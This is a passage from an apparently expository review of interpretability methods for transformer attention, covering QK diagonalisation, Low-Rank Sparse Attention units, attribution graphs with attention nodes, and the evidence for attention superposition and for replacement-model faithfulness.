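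Jermyn and colleagues added attention-output features to attribution graphs alongside cross-layer transcoders. These features showed the layer and token at which attention had acted. They helped less than the researchers had hoped, because they often resembled features already in the graph or were easy to guess from them. Versions that spanned several layers simplified the graphs somewhat. Kamath and colleagues later chose residual-stream SAEs for their head loadings because errors build up less with these.

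### Learning the pattern itself

QK diagonalisation tries to explain the attention patterns directly. One encoder turns a head's query into query features, and another turns its key into key features. The first query feature interacts only with the first key feature, the second with the second, and so on. The reconstructed score is

$$\hat{s}_{qk} = \sum_i f_i(q)\, g_i(k)$$

where $f_i$ and $g_i$ are the activations of the two features in pair $i$. A softmax turns these scores into a pattern, and training compares it with the head's real pattern. The method gets its name because it keeps only the diagonal of the table of all possible feature pairs. With 1,000 features on each side, there are 1,000 pairs to interpret instead of a million.

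The researchers struggled to find a setup that reconstructed the attention patterns with a normalised error of about 0.25 or less while using far fewer active features than the head has dimensions. In almost every version, roughly a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many features were available. Most of the other features never activated when the researchers studied single heads. In studies of all the heads in a layer together, the other features tended to cancel out, because half raised the scores and half lowered them.

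The method produced interesting induction features, including ones for surnames, for syllables in words starting with C or K, and for words about directions. But because it explains little besides induction, it can't show why a head selects the right answer to a question.

Jermyn and colleagues suspect that the design is at fault and that a reasonable number of one-dimensional matches may be too few to reproduce the patterns, so they turned to features with several dimensions on each side. The strict pairing of query and key features could also contribute, since Wynroe and Sharkey's earlier dictionaries let any query feature interact with any key feature and seemed to reconstruct GPT-2's patterns very accurately.

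### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

Lorsa replaces a layer's heads with thousands of much narrower units. Each unit reads one direction, $w_v$, at earlier tokens and writes one direction, $w_o$, at the current token. Its activation at position $q$ is

$$z_q = \sum_k A_{qk}\,(w_v \cdot x_k)$$

and it adds $z_q w_o$ to the layer's output. At each token, only a fixed number of units with the largest activations write anything. Training minimises the difference between their combined output and that of the original layer.

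A unit's activation is a sum over tokens, so it is easy to see which tokens it came from. If a unit attends to two tokens with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and reads 4 at the first and 0 at the second, its activation is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.8, all from the first token.

Each unit computes $A_{qk}$ from learned queries and keys, so it doesn't depend on the original heads' patterns. The researchers wanted the queries and keys to be one-dimensional as well, but accuracy dropped severely when they had fewer dimensions than those of the original heads, or when there were fewer separate QK circuits than original heads. They therefore kept the full number of dimensions and limited the parameter count by having groups of units share a QK circuit.

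| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Units per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate QK circuits | 96 | 256 |
| Units sharing each circuit | 64 | 128 |
| Active units per token | 64 | 128 |

The researchers acknowledge that a group of units with a shared QK circuit is almost an ordinary attention head. But an ordinary head can write in all its dimensions at every token, whereas on average less than one unit per group is active.

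To measure how readable the units are, the researchers asked GPT-4o to describe each one from examples and then predict its behaviour on others. They compared the scores with those of equally large SAEs in Pythia-160M. Lorsa did better in 6 of 24 comparisons, worse in 3, and about the same in 15. Both Lorsa and the SAEs scored lower in deeper layers. Narrowing each unit to one direction therefore seems to make attention about as readable as SAE features.

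Some units resemble known kinds of attention head, including ones that complete acronyms, continue number sequences or suppress copying. The ICLR 2026 version of the paper also reports induction units that match characters rather than whole tokens.

In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, units work together to identify the numbers in the prompt "36+62=". Three units bring information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three. Three other units identify 62 in the same way, through a final digit of 2 and two overlapping ranges.

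Other units attend from all the later tokens in a sentence back to words on one topic, such as the presidency. The researchers guess that these units keep the topic available so that the model continues with suitable words.

The researchers also trace a Lorsa unit's attention to SAE features by removing one feature at a time from the unit's query or key input and measuring how much its attention pattern changes. For a unit that performs induction by predicting a repeated "you", the main query features indicate that the current token is a word such as "with", "thank" or "do". The main key features indicate that the token at the key position is "you" and that one of those words came before it.

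Most of the method's units never become active, however, which wastes computation. The reconstruction errors are usually larger than those of SAEs, but SAEs have the easier task of reproducing their own input. The researchers also found no cases in which one unit's output affected a later unit's queries or keys. They did trace such a circuit for induction in a two-layer model after replacing both its attention and MLP layers, but that model was too simple to show much else.

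### Graphs with attention nodes

OpenMOSS has since combined Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, April 2026) announced that Neuronpedia could generate graphs from such a model for Qwen3-1.7B. The Lorsa sets listed on Neuronpedia have about 16,000 units per layer, with 64 active at a time.

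In these graphs, attention units are nodes drawn as triangles, while transcoder features are circles. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* explains that selecting a triangle also shows the query and key features that contributed most to the unit's attention, both separately and in pairs. On a prompt like the Aunt Sally one, a user could therefore see in one place why a unit attended to "Sally" and what it copied from there. Because each unit belongs to one layer, an edge also no longer has to sum every route through the heads in several layers.

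The Qwen graphs are the most direct open equivalent of the graphs Kamath and colleagues built for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they replace the model's attention heads, whereas the Haiku graphs link each edge to the real heads. If the lists of query and key features cover only one token's score, they also won't show what lowered the scores of competing tokens.

Neither the announcement nor Neuronpedia's page gives any measure of how faithful the graphs are, such as how often the replacement model predicts the same next token as Qwen, how much of a typical graph consists of errors, or how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions. These measurements matter more than they did for earlier replacement models, which reused the original attention heads. Replacing the heads adds a new source of error, and a unit that attends to the wrong token could cause errors in every later layer. Until someone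 publishes these measurements, the graphs are best treated as a source of hypotheses to test in Qwen itself.

### How strong is the evidence for attention superposition?

Much of the motivation for these designs is the idea that a model's own heads are the wrong units to study. One reason is that a head may serve several functions, and another is the attention superposition hypothesis, that one behaviour is spread over several heads. If this hypothesis is true, explaining a single head's attention score could be misleading, because the score would also reflect unrelated behaviours and the rest of the explanation would lie in other heads.

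Superposition across attention heads is possible in principle. Anthropic researchers constructed a toy example in which two heads share five known attention behaviours. The evidence in real language models is less direct.

Jermyn and colleagues trained versions of the multi-token transcoder in which each feature could use only one head. These versions usually needed two to four times as many active features to reconstruct a layer equally well. Their features also looked worse and much more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated. The researchers say these results moderately increased their confidence in superposition.

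The researchers also looked for behaviours spread across layers. They trained SAEs on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10, both separately and together. The joint SAE needed only about half as many active features for the same error. This is weaker evidence of shared behaviour than it may seem, because both layers read from the same residual stream. If a concept is still present at layer 10, a joint SAE can describe it once where separate SAEs describe it twice, whether or not the heads share a function. The researchers also chose these two layers because they had the clearest induction heads.

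The Lorsa paper counts how many original heads each unit in Pythia-160M draws on by finding the smallest number of heads that account for 90% of the unit's output. About half the units draw on a single head, a quarter on two, an eighth on three and an eighth on more. (The main text reports that about a quarter of the units are spread over several heads, but the appendix breakdown implies about half.) Under this strict threshold, a unit that got 89% of its output from one head would still count as drawing on at least two.

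Much of this could be explained by heads that do the same thing. The unit for a repeated "you" draws almost equally on two heads, both induction heads. A learned unit would naturally combine such heads, but we could still understand each of them alone.

In May 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that they suspect some attention behaviours are spread over several heads, but they know of no confirmed example in a real language model. They would accept as an example a behaviour that is hard to understand from any one head but clear from a few heads together. They would also accept a behaviour hidden in the weak activity of many heads, each of which seems to do something else when strongly active. They exclude Haiku's character-counting heads because each is interpretable by itself.

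The closest candidate is probably the previous-token mechanism found by the weight decomposition across most heads in one layer of a small model. But at least one of those heads is recognisable as a previous-token head on its own, so the mechanism may not meet Luger and colleagues' standard either.

The comparison with MLP neurons that inspired the hypothesis has also been challenged. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons that seemed to have unrelated jobs in an early image model. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. The essay recommends studying a network's own parts before training a second model to reconstruct them. Its argument concerns neurons, so it doesn't show that heads are equally clean,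 but it does give less reason to assume superposition in heads by default.

### Copying one direction at a time

Each unit in multi-token transcoders, attention-output SAEs and Lorsa writes in a single direction. Luger and colleagues object that behaviours such as copying need many directions, so these methods split each one into many units when it might be easier to understand as a single unit.

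Lorsa's results for Pythia-160M, for example, include separate units for induction on last names, on abbreviations, on the word fragment "ve", after "and" or "with", and in Italian. A list of such units could grow very long without including the simple rule that the model repeats whatever followed last time. The answer-selection head in Haiku, which seems to copy any content marked as relevant, might be split up in the same way.

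One possible reply is to group the units after training. Induction features in multi-token transcoders often have nearly identical head weights, and grouping features by these weights also produced sensible clusters for other behaviours, such as predicting brackets and punctuation. In Lorsa, units with the same QK circuit already form groups. Units within a group often have related but distinct functions, although some groups had no clear common meaning.

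Jermyn and colleagues looked for a gap between small and large clusters, but found a smooth range of sizes, even when they used features that spanned two layers. A gap would have made grouping easier by separating behaviours into two distinct kinds, such as narrow rules and broad copying. The smooth range suggests that some copying features carry a little information and others a lot, so any boundary between one behaviour and several related ones will be partly a matter of choice.

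The split units also have an advantage in a graph for one prompt, because a unit for copying last names shows what the model copied, while a node labelled only "copying" would not. The objection is stronger when the aim is to describe a head or a whole model. Jermyn and colleagues suggested training multi-token transcoders whose features can have different numbers of dimensions, so that one size wouldn't have to fit everything. The penalty they designed for the replacement layer would also have avoided splitting up copying, but they couldn't train that design well.

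### Would the model give the same reason?

Lorsa can be used to explain why its own units attend to a token. The original model may have attended there for a different reason, because training compares only the outputs, not the attention patterns.

Different attention patterns can produce the same output. Suppose that "Sally" appears twice in a text, and an original head attends to each mention with a weight of 0.5. If a unit would read 4 at either mention, its activation is 4 whether it divides its attention equally or attends only to the first mention. In the second case, an explanation of why the unit attends only to the first mention would not describe how the original head works. Training on many texts should rule out many of these differences, since the unit must also produce the right output when only one mention is present, but it isn't guaranteed to rule out all of them.

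In the Lorsa paper, the researchers trained one version with random initial QK weights, one that started from the original model's QK weights and could change them, and one that kept the original weights fixed. The first two left 11.3% and 11.2% of the variation in the layer's output unexplained, and the third left 12.4%. The paper concludes that Lorsa learns something in its QK circuits that the original ones do not contain.

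If so, that is a reason for caution, because the original layer's attention patterns were computed using only its own QK circuits, and anything absent from those circuits can't explain where it attended. A more favourable interpretation is that an original head's pattern may mix several behaviours, and a unit that represents only one of them might need a cleaner pattern than any head has. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, but the gap of about one percentage point suggests that most of Lorsa's accuracy doesn't depend on new patterns.

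QK attributions avoid this problem because they split the score that the model itself computed, but they explain only one head at a time, even when a behaviour involves several. Lorsa's units are neater, but their connection to the model is less certain. Draye and colleagues' sparse version of GPT-2 has a similar tradeoff, since its attention patterns are real but belong to a different model.

Interventions could show how much is lost. Shabalin and Piotrowski propose that disturbing a replacement model should have the same effect as disturbing the original. For attention, researchers could take the features that supposedly made a Lorsa unit attend to a token, suppress them in the original model's queries or keys, and check whether the original heads attend less to that token. The Lorsa paper reports removing units to see which ones matter for a task, but this tests whether a unit's output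 matters, not why the unit attends to a token.

Luger and colleagues suggest trying these designs on a few early heads that people already understand. The line-width head would be a demanding test, because a good replacement should divide it into separate units for years, long words and line breaks. The unit for years should also attend strongly in 1986 but not in 1987, as the head does.

Researchers outside Anthropic may have to do much of this work on open models. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand networks fully to research that could help with safety within about 18 months.
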